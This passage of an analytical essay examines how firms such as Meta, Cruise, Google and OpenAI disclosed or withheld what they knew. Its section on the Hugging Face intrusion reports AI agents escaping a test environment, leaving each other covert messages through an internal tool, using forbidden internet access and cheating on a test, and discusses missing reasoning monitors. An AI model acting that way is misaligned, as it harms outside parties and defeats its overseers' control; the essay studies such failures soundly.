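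When Meta told the public that surveys can't show causation, it also left out an experiment designed to overcome that problem, though it had known about the pilot for a year. Meta may have considered the pilot worthless, but readers of the annotated slides couldn't judge that for themselves.

Publishing part of a result can mislead as well. In 2018 Meta surveyed 20,000 American Facebook users about "problematic use", roughly a loss of control that disrupts sleep, work or relationships. Internally, it estimated that 55% of users had a mild form and 3.1% a severe one. Its published research gave 3.1% "as an upper bound". That figure may fit a strict definition, but the paper's readers were unlikely to guess that Meta had also counted a mild form. A larger survey in 2019, with revised questions and participants from several countries, produced a figure of 12.5%. According to the brief, Meta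 never published it.

In July 2026 Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, told a Tennessee jury that Meta had limited who inside the company could see the findings of a large study of young Instagram users' harmful experiences (Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta restricted internal study showing harms to young users, US jury hears*). If he is right, some of the people designing Instagram may not have known what its researchers had found.

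### Lawyers in virtual-reality research

In 2025 six current and former Meta researchers gave Congress sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents, alleging that company lawyers had shaped or suppressed research on child safety, particularly in virtual reality. One of them, Jason Sattizahn, told senators in written answers (*Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, 2025) that lawyers reviewed sensitive studies at every stage. He said they blocked some because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data, told researchers to collect less incriminating information, and decided who could read the reports. He also said that after Haugen's disclosures, lawyers edited the results of nearly every report he published at Meta.

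Another former researcher told senators that she couldn't give the percentage of children harmed in virtual reality because Meta "would not allow me to conduct that research". *The jury is asking about punitive damages read into that*, an advocacy newsletter from Tech Oversight, quotes her testimony.

Meta denied that lawyers approve or reject studies or edit results. It said it had no blanket ban on research about children under 13 and had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. A spokeswoman said the researchers' documents had been "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". Sattizahn replied that nobody had alleged a blanket ban, and that he and the other five had carried out many of the 180 studies themselves. The allegation is that lawyers removed material from studies, and the number of studies approved doesn't rebut it.

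Meta erased the record of an interview in which a mother described sexual harm to her child. Its spokeswoman said privacy rules require companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's verifiable consent. Sattizahn answered that the team hadn't questioned the child, had kept no identifying details, and had the mother's consent.

According to Sattizahn, the rule Meta cited didn't require the deletion. Meta's lawyers may still have worried that a mother's story could identify her child, and deleting more than the law requires is a common precaution. Sattizahn says their stated reason was that the material was "too risky", which could refer to the child's privacy or to Meta's liability. Drafts from before and after legal review would show whether lawyers changed findings or only corrected overstatements, but some may be privileged.

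### OpenAI's economists

The evidence about OpenAI is thinner. In 2025 WIRED reported that the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. Four people, speaking anonymously, said this had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team. One of those who left was Tom Cunningham, who departed in September. In a parting message he described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's de facto advocacy arm, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, which reproduces part of the WIRED article.

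OpenAI responded that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's work to cover AI's use, benefits and effects on society, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. OpenAI's account and the staffer's can both be true, because a larger team can publish more papers and still avoid unwelcome subjects.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, addressed the complaint in an internal memo. Futurism's *Closed Book* reports that he argued OpenAI should take responsibility for outcomes and "build solutions" as well as publish on "hard subjects". He did not write that OpenAI had held anything back, but the memo does suggest that management wanted its economists to do something other than describe problems, which is close to what Cunningham objected to. Unlike in Meta's case, nobody has publicly identified a specific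 finding that OpenAI withheld. A list of papers that the team proposed and the company declined to publish would be much better evidence than the departures.

### What a firm pays for knowing

A firm that studies the harm its products do creates evidence against itself. Suppose a study has a 40% chance of finding that the messaging company's late-night notifications keep teenagers awake. Switching them off would cost the company $10 million in lost use. Leaving them on after that finding would cost an expected $20 million in extra damages, because the study would come out in discovery. The company would therefore switch them off if the result was bad. This gives the study an expected cost of $4 million (40% of $10 million) plus the price of running it, and the company can avoid both by not doing the study.

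Shielding such studies from lawsuits wouldn't necessarily help. If the extra damages fell to $5 million, the expected cost of investigating would drop to $2 million, but the company would now leave the notifications on regardless of what it found. Penalizing firms that don't investigate works better in this example. If courts or regulators imposed an expected penalty of more than $4 million plus the price of the study, the company would do better to investigate and act.

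Social media companies' internal research used to be less likely to become evidence in court. Section 230, a U.S. law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, often ended lawsuits before discovery, the stage when each side must hand over relevant documents. In the two cases that Meta lost in March 2026, judges let claims about product design and consumer protection proceed, and discovery was "where the cases were won", according to Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026). After the verdicts, Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* warned company lawyers that every internal debate about engagement features was now potential evidence.

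TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms* reports that Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, said the company's research teams once had more freedom. It also describes technology firms cutting safety research and outsiders' access to data. The National CIO Review's *Meta’s Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* reports that researchers fear AI companies will study their models' technical behaviour and neglect the models' effects on users, especially children.

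These are mostly warnings, and nobody seems to have counted the studies that firms cancelled. If Sattizahn is right, Meta's lawyers tightened their control after the 2021 leak, so the verdicts can't have started the trend. Embarrassment may have been enough to start it. When Meta planned a study of 4,000 American teenagers in 2023, one employee objected to its acronym, MYST, because a cute name would sound more interesting "when/if it leaks".

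The incentive also makes companies hard to compare. Horwitz noted that the districts' allegations against TikTok, Snap and Google were less detailed than those against Meta. Those companies may have behaved better, or they may have done less research for lawyers to find.

Outsiders can do some of the work without a company's permission. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), researchers recruited 625 people and paid some of them $80 to stop using AI. The controls received $5.71. At the study's rate of $40 a week, the first group apparently stopped for two weeks and the controls for one day. The participants knew they had given up AI, so Meta's objection to Mercury applies here too. Outside researchers also rarely have the companies' usage logs, which Mercury was going to use.

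## Incident reports that left out what the firm knew

After an accident, a company has to tell reporters and regulators something within hours, often before its own staff understand what happened. If the first account leaves out an important fact, it may be that nobody at the company had discovered it yet, that someone knew it but hadn't told the people who gave the account, or that those people knew it and didn't mention it. Outsiders can tell these situations apart only by learning who knew what, and when. They seldom learn this, but a law firm's report on Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company, comes close to showing it.

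### Cruise's first day

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, throwing her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told officials. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. Cruise filed the resulting report with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024), and the programmer Dan Luu published detailed notes on it.

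| Time | Inside Cruise | What Cruise told outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| After 10:17 p.m. | A contractor at the scene photographs blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the car | Cruise gives police a 14-second video, which ends before the dragging |
| 12:53 a.m. | Executives have seen only the short video | A press statement says the Nissan caused the accident |
| 3:45 a.m. | Matt Wood, director of systems integrity, tells a chat channel of 77 employees that the car drove on after the collision | Nothing new |
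| 6:00 to 6:45 a.m. | Crisis managers discuss the dragging, and the full 45-second video arrives | Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and his communications chief decide not to change the statement or give reporters the full video |
| 10:05 to 11:30 a.m. | More than 100 employees have been told of the dragging | Wood shows the video to the mayor's office, the federal road safety agency (NHTSA) and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and nobody from Cruise mentions the dragging |
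| 1:40 p.m. | | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video |
| 2:37 p.m. | | Cruise's written report to NHTSA omits the dragging |
| 3:30 p.m. | | City transport, police and fire officials watch the video, notice the dragging and ask about it |

The press statement was incomplete because the executives who edited it apparently didn't know about the dragging. At 1:12 a.m. Prashanthi Raman, a vice-president for government affairs, asked Wood for a clip that showed the woman landing in front of the car "and then cut it there". Wood did not report the dragging until two and a half hours later, so quoting Raman's message without its time could make it look like part of a cover-up.

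Cruise had the evidence for hours before its leaders understood it. The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system didn't alert anyone until 6:28, when it had processed the rest of the car's data. The contractor's photographs were in a database by 2:23.

By 6:45 a.m. Cruise could no longer claim ignorance, but it kept giving reporters an incomplete account, including a video that stopped just before its own car hit the woman. When *Forbes* asked about the dragging on 5 October, Cruise declined to comment and stood by its statement. Aaron McLear, the communications chief, had written that the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press", according to Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024).

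The omission from the press account was therefore deliberate, though some of the reasons were defensible. Early news stories had blamed Cruise's car for the whole accident, and executives felt "under siege". Interviewees also said Vogt wanted to show only a few seconds of video to avoid displaying the woman's injuries. That is a good reason to withhold footage, but Cruise could still have described the dragging.

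### Letting the video speak for itself

Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise intended to tell regulators about the dragging. Its staff planned to play the full video, let the "video speak for itself" and answer any questions. But at the three morning meetings, trouble with Wood's home internet probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly. Two people familiar with the footage told Insurance Journal that the dragging was easy to miss anyway.

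The afternoon meeting shows that the plan could work. Wood played the video several times without technical trouble, and the officials asked about the dragging. In the morning, nobody had asked why a car had driven 20 feet with a woman underneath it, which should have made Wood and his colleagues suspect that the officials hadn't seen this. They could have told the officials in one sentence. Cruise's January 2024 announcement of the Quinn Emanuel findings did describe how the car had pulled forward and dragged her.

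Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that same day, which is good evidence that it wasn't trying to keep the dragging from the agency. But less than an hour later, it left the dragging out of a written report, and a bad internet connection can't explain that omission. A second report, on 11 October, also left it out. Quinn Emanuel found that the paralegal who submitted the second report had checked for updates first, but nobody had said to add the dragging, which looks like poor coordination. The DMV asked for a more complete video on 10 October and received the full one three days later.

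A source quoted in Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) said staff briefing regulators learned of the dragging "on the fly" as they watched the video with officials. That may be true of some staff, but it can't be true of Wood, who had reported the dragging to his colleagues at 3:45 a.m. and played the video at each meeting. Staff preparing for the NHTSA briefing had also discussed the dragging at 9:05.

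### What Cruise later admitted

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a basic misunderstanding of what Cruise owed the government and the public. It concluded that the evidence so far did "not establish" that anyone had sought to mislead regulators, which is weaker than finding that they had acted honestly. The lawyers worked for Cruise and General Motors, did not interview the regulators, and could not determine which video the DMV had seen. Their conclusion also did not cover whether anyone had sought to mislead the press.

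The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. Carscoops reported that by January 2024 the U.S. Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating. Cruise agreed to settlements of $112,500 with the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million with NHTSA. In November 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deal that let it avoid prosecution if it kept to the terms.

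This admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion on intent, although the law firm had described its findings as provisional. It is strong evidence that the report to NHTSA was false, because admitting to a crime goes against a company's interest. However, companies sometimes admit to things they would contest at trial to avoid a conviction, which could harm them far more than the fine. The admission also doesn't show which employees meant to mislead the agency.

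### Google+ and the memo about regulators

In March 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had let outside apps read profile details that users hadn't made public, such as email addresses, occupations and ages. It fixed the flaw but didn't tell the public for seven months.

On 8 October *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the exposure and quoted an internal memo in which Google's legal and policy staff warned senior executives that disclosure would probably bring "immediate regulatory interest" and comparisons with Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal. They thought disclosure would almost guarantee that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, would have to testify before Congress.

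Google announced the flaw the same day and gave a different reason for its silence. It said its privacy office had considered the type of data, whether Google could identify the users to inform, whether there was evidence of misuse, and whether users or developers could do anything in response. The flaw met none of these thresholds for telling users. Google kept the relevant logs for just two weeks, so it could say only that up to 500,000 accounts might be affected.

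The flaw dated from 2015, and the logs covered less than 2% of the time it had existed. This supports Google's claim that it couldn't identify everyone affected, but weakens its claim to have found no misuse.

Google's criteria covered notifying individual users and don't explain why it made no general announcement in March. It made one in October, when a newspaper already had the story, without having identified the users.

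Google knew the facts when it stayed silent, whereas undiscovered facts could explain Cruise's first press statement. It is unclear how much fear of regulators contributed to Google's silence. According to the *Journal*, an internal committee had already decided not to notify users when Pichai learned of the plan. If the committee discussed the memo, the public rationale was incomplete, and regulatory attention may have been decisive. The privacy office's criteria may have been the real reason if the committee never saw the memo. The committee's minutes would be much better evidence than the memo alone.

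Shareholders sued Google's parent company, Alphabet. In its quarterly reports in April and July 2018, Alphabet had told investors that its risks had not materially changed, without mentioning the flaw. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit ruled that shareholders had plausibly alleged that these reports were misleading. The judges had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true, so they made no finding about Google's motives. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024 without admitting wrongdoing, and no trial tested the privacy office's explanation against the memo.

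### OpenAI's accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to investigate, and on 20 July they connected the intrusion to their own agents and told Hugging Face. On 21 July OpenAI announced that it was responsible (OpenAI, 2026).

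OpenAI told the public the most important fact within about a day of learning it, but the history of the incident took much longer to come out.

| Date | What OpenAI's account added |
|---|---|
| 21 July | Its models broke into Hugging Face; one of them is a "pre-release" model |
| 28 July | That model was an internal research prototype, never intended for release; agents had also used a few exposed accounts on other services |
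| 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference | Agents had been leaving each other messages through an internal software tool since May |
| 26 August, technical report | Staff received an alert on 27 June and advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 26 August, blog post | Early signals "should have" led to an earlier response |
| September | OpenAI had at first seen the incident mainly as a security problem |

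OpenAI described its first findings as preliminary, and one day is very little time to reconstruct two months of activity. But the company already knew some of what it left out. On 5 July its security staff had found that an intruder had gained administrator control of the internal tool through which the agents later escaped. They took the tool offline and reported the flaw to its maker, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. The 21 July announcement called the test environment "highly isolated" and mentioned none of this. OpenAI may not yet have connected the intrusion to the escape, but that explanation is less plausible for the update a week later, which discussed flaws in the same tool and again left out the intrusion.

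OpenAI also wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". This was true of the activity on its own network, but Hugging Face had detected and disclosed the break-in days earlier. OpenAI did credit Hugging Face's team in the next paragraph.

Critics responded before the full report came out. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, called the announcement primarily a PR exercise and only secondarily an admission of fault. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency", including the details of the hack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company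 was still investigating. That reason may be honest, and OpenAI did publish the promised technical report about five weeks after its first announcement.

### The June alert

According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test that were using the internal tool as an improvised message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI did not explain their reasoning. A month earlier, another internal team had seen an agent using the message board and had also seen instances of forbidden internet access.

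OpenAI said that the leaders who dealt with the compromise in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. If so, the information had reached people in at least two parts of the company but not those in charge of the response. Cruise was in a similar position during the hours its contractor's photographs sat in a database, but OpenAI's gap lasted weeks. The gap suggests poor coordination before the intrusion, but doesn't explain why OpenAI waited until late August to disclose the June alert.

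OpenAI published two documents on 26 August. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post for a wider audience, it wrote that they "should have". The blog post was the franker apology, and it acknowledged weaknesses in how staff escalated warnings. It described the observations in May but left out what most needed an apology, the June alert and the decision to let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* did report the June alert, near the top of the article.

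In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* gave a broader explanation for the company's early response. It said that OpenAI had initially understood the incident primarily as a security issue, and only later as the result of models resorting to unacceptable strategies to solve hard tasks. The July announcement partly supports this. OpenAI had filed it under "Security", and most of the remedies concerned security. But the announcement also said that the models had gone to "extreme lengths" to cheat on a test, and that their alignment needed strengthening. OpenAI therefore already had much of the later explanation in July, though it did not yet emphasise it.

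### Emails about monitoring

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident. None of OpenAI's accounts had mentioned this. The employees worried that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, and the employees said no new security measures followed. OpenAI responded that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems. Marcus (2026) reproduced the opening of the article in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

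The *Times* had seen the employees' messages, which makes its account stronger than an ordinary anonymous one. The executives answered the warning and rejected it, so "ignored" isn't quite the right word.

The emails matter because OpenAI had publicly explained why it ran the tests with fewer safeguards. In July it said it had switched off the protections used in its products because the test was meant to measure hacking ability. That explains the lack of filters that block hacking, which would lower the scores, but not the lack of monitors that read an agent's reasoning and alert staff, which could run without affecting the scores. In August OpenAI disclosed that such monitors had not been running on these tests. It estimated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

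If the executives' reply covered these tests, the release schedule was an internal reason for the lack of monitoring, and perhaps the decisive one. But the model that did most of the damage was a prototype that OpenAI says it never planned to release, so a release deadline doesn't obviously explain why nobody was monitoring it. The schedule would better explain the lack of monitoring for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released but played a smaller part in the intrusion. The full email exchange would show which tests the employees meant.

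### Terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI also invited outsiders to investigate. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

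| Term | What the investigators and OpenAI agreed or did |
|---|---|
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, though virtually all the data came from 7 July or later |
| Questions | Seven, all about the models, their instructions and their behaviour; OpenAI asked for one of them |
| Time on site | Two days planned, six in the end, over three visits |
| Access | About 1,300 transcripts and conversations with nine researchers, but no access to the main model and no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
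| Redactions | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
| Money | No payment, but about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis |

The investigators said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. One redaction they noted concerned how the main model was trained and used. They also changed their report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication or check its claims.

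One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, commented that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could remove what it didn't like and the investigators would need its goodwill to examine the next incident. The same reader praised the investigators' work and wanted neutral investigators to have the kind of access that the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. Another complained that the scope was far too narrow. Others replied that OpenAI had invited the team back twice when its first data proved inadequate, and that the result was much better than the company's account alone. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that METR thanked OpenAI for sharing the transcripts and said this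 set "an excellent precedent".

The outside report deserves a good deal of trust on what the agents did. It draws on the agents' own messages, includes unflattering findings and describes the weaknesses of its methods at length. It also fills at least one gap in OpenAI's account by summarising the prompt given to the agents, which Forlini noted OpenAI had omitted.

The terms matter more for what OpenAI's staff knew. The alert of 27 June fell within the agreed dates, but none of the seven questions covered how staff responded to warnings, and OpenAI's investigation process was explicitly out of scope. At Cruise, by contrast, Quinn Emanuel's job was to find out what the company knew and whom it told, and it had unlimited access to employees and documents, though as a paid adviser it had a reason to go easy on its client. METR and Redwood depended less on OpenAI for money, but the terms kept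 them from examining what its staff knew.

Outside researchers also depend on employees' willingness to talk to them. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that in October three researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed alleged that it had punished them for speaking up about safety or working with outsiders, which the company denied.

State officials can ask about the June alert without OpenAI's permission. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company over the incident, and other states told it to preserve internal documents, Axios reported. The on-call staff's messages from 27 June would be good records to examine first.

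## OpenAI's commitments on openness, structure and safety review

In May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, deliberated for about two hours before rejecting Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI on the grounds that he had filed it too late. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million, had accused Altman and Brockman of betraying a charity by turning it into a profit-making business. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors' verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reports that Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, called the decision "technical" and planned to appeal, while OpenAI's lawyer accepted that it left the question open.

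A verdict on the merits might not have settled much about safety either. Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that the case concerned breach of charitable trust and was "not a trial on the safety of AI", according to Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman — Day 4*.

The trial put hundreds of exhibits and the testimony of more than 20 witnesses on the record, but the court made no finding about OpenAI's reasons. The best evidence is therefore records made at the time of the decisions, followed by sworn testimony.

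### How open OpenAI meant to be

OpenAI's December 2015 launch announcement said researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that the organisation would share any patents with the world. That month Altman had added a line about "disseminating AI technology as broadly as possible" to a draft mission statement, according to PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*.

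Three weeks after the launch, Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, emailed Musk, Altman and Brockman about an article on the dangers of open AI research. According to the article, publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous, with enough hardware, to build an unsafe system. Sutskever thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He considered sharing everything the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

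This email was written at the time, by and to people who ran the organisation. It contains two reasons missing from the announcement, that openness would attract researchers and that safety would eventually require secrecy. OpenAI itself published the email in 2024 to rebut Musk, so less flattering messages on the subject may exist. Still, Musk's reply makes it hard for him to argue that OpenAI deceived him about sharing research.

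Other people, such as scientists who joined OpenAI in 2016 because it published its work, had more reason to feel misled. They had no way of knowing that its leaders already expected to stop publishing. OpenAI told the public in April 2018, when its charter predicted that "safety and security concerns" would reduce its publishing.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, but withheld the full version, citing concerns about malicious use. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. This conduct suggests that safety was the real reason, since a firm that wanted to keep GPT-2 from its rivals probably wouldn't have published it within nine months. The delay also brought OpenAI a lot of publicity, which may have been a motive, but that wouldn't explain why it checked for misuse between releases.

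By March 2023 the reasons had changed. In its GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and methods, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Sutskever told *The Verge* that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition. He was not under oath, but he had little to gain from admitting this.

OpenAI deserves some credit for naming the commercial reason in its report. Had it mentioned only safety, its public rationale would probably have been incomplete. However, the admission makes the 2016 email less useful for explaining why OpenAI withheld GPT-4's details. The email shows that OpenAI's founders expected to publish less, but they discussed safety as the reason, and OpenAI gave the public the same reason in its charter. Neither document would have led a reader to expect competition to be the main reason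 for withholding those details.

### What the founders wanted from the nonprofit

The 2015 announcement also said that OpenAI, as a nonprofit, aimed to build value for everyone rather than for shareholders. OpenAI's incorporation document, which PC Gamer quotes, said the organization was "not organized for the private gain of any person". At trial, OpenAI argued that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk knew this.

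By 2017 the founders, including Musk, had decided that they needed a for-profit company to attract staff and raise money, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand* (2026). They couldn't agree on who would control it. Musk wrote that September that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly. Sutskever and Brockman didn't want any one person to have absolute control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities in every area.

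When Sutskever set out these objections, Musk told the others to "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would give no more money until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

Brockman was much less enthusiastic about the non-profit in his private notes from November 2017. He and Sutskever had concluded that "we truly want the b-corp", a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. He wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected a nasty fight in which Musk would "correctly" say they hadn't been honest about still wanting the for-profit, "just without him".

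Brockman wrote the notes while he was helping to make the decision, and he probably didn't expect anyone else to read them. He used the words "it was a lie" to describe a statement he didn't want to make, although they sound like a confession. The passage about Musk is more damaging, because it shows Brockman foresaw that keeping quiet would mislead a major donor.

PC Gamer reports that the founders did raise the b-corp idea with Musk in December but did not tell him they were determined to go ahead whether or not he joined. In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, a go-between, told Musk that OpenAI's leaders still weren't sure whether to remain a nonprofit. She may not have known what Brockman wanted, and he may also have become less certain since November.

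The notes are good evidence that two founders wanted to abandon the nonprofit structure while OpenAI was still publicly presenting itself as a nonprofit, but they provide little evidence about 2015. Musk would have needed similar notes from before his first donations to show that the original promise was false.

### Money, control and the 2019 company

OpenAI created a for-profit arm in March 2019, with a cap on investors' returns. It said it needed billions of dollars for computing and staff. Altman likewise argued on the stand that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

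The internal record supports him, and the need for capital was very likely a decisive reason. The founders had discussed that need since 2017, and Musk had agreed with them. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher who criticised the company in her testimony, accepted under cross-examination that its goal probably required significant funding, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

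PC Gamer attributes to Brockman an August 2017 document that describes the moment as "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and includes the question "What will take me to $1B?" Brockman, whose stake in OpenAI is now worth about $30 billion, testified that its mission was his first priority.

OpenAI would probably have become a for-profit even if Brockman hadn't wanted to be rich, since the need for money had persuaded founders who agreed on little else. Altman supported the change even though he told Musk in August 2018 that he didn't currently plan to take any equity. Brockman's wish for wealth may have had more effect on the terms. OpenAI did need equity of some kind to compete for researchers, but it could have raised outside capital without giving Brockman, its president, so large a share.

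OpenAI responded that Musk had accepted a for-profit company as long as he could control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Musk's message about initial control, written at the time, supports this. Altman also testified under oath that Musk had sought a merger with Tesla and wanted his control of OpenAI to pass to his children, but Altman was a defendant in Musk's lawsuit. In 2022, Musk told Altman that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation was "a bait and switch", and Altman replied that OpenAI had offered Musk equity, which he hadn't wanted.

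Musk's motives are relevant to whether OpenAI deceived him, but they matter much less to the public, which hadn't seen these messages and could rely only on OpenAI's statements.

In one undated exhibit, the writer decides that "being the Kings of AI is not so bad". PC Gamer guesses that Altman wrote it around 2018, but without a confirmed author or date, it can't be matched with any decision and proves very little about anyone.

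OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand* (2026) reports that the nonprofit still exists, although Musk argues that OpenAI has sidelined it. Local News Matters found that the nonprofit's board and the for-profit company's board have the same members except for one person. The nonprofit is supposed to overrule the company when profit and mission conflict, so directors would have to overrule themselves. This is an inference from the boards' shared membership, and a record of the nonprofit's directors blocking something the company wanted would count against it.

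### Review by the Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review models before release. Microsoft said in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) that models with certain levels of capability triggered a review "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment", and that GPT-4 had gone through this process.

Former insiders have described three occasions when the process failed or nearly did. They are easy to confuse, and Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* conflates the second and third.

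| Episode | What happened, according to former insiders | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New GPT-4 features, winter 2022 | Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three features, but it had approved only one | Insider accounts in a journalist's book |
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Microsoft released a version through its Bing search engine before the safety board had reviewed it | Microsoft's own admission, later supported by sworn testimony |
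| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Altman said the legal department had decided that the model didn't need a review, which was wrong | Sworn testimony, with a supporting message |

The account of the GPT-4 features comes from a book by *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, which *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises. Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, later discovered the discrepancy. In 2024 she said, according to Fortune (2024), that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about formal safety processes "on multiple occasions", so they could hardly tell how well those processes worked. Minutes of the safety board's decisions would show which features it had approved and when.

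### The release in India

Campbell testified about the Indian release. She didn't think the model had posed a huge risk, but she wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents while the stakes were low. By then, Microsoft had already admitted testing GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. The admission reversed an earlier denial, according to a 2024 letter to Altman from two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan. It is strong evidence because it contradicts the company's own account.

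The release makes Microsoft's 2023 statement to the British government about the safety process inaccurate, or at least incomplete. GPT-4 went through a review, but only after some members of the public had used it. Whoever wrote the statement may not have known about this failure, one of the most important in the process, since Microsoft's first response to the allegation was also wrong.

Semafor found posts from 2022 on a Microsoft forum in which users in India complained about the new Bing chatbot. One tester reported that it had told her she was "irrelevant and doomed", and another thought Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. A customer service representative who replied didn't seem to know what the posts were about. If these testers were using the unreviewed version of GPT-4, the missed review had visible consequences, even if nobody was in danger.

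OpenAI's directors learned about Microsoft's release in India from an employee rather than from Altman. This became one of several concerns that led them to remove him briefly in 2023. These facts do not show that Altman approved the release or deliberately kept it from the directors.

### Murati's testimony

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a recorded deposition that Altman had told her the legal department had exempted a new model from the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said, "No." She had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and his account didn't match Altman's. She sent the model to the board anyway as a precaution, according to Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*.

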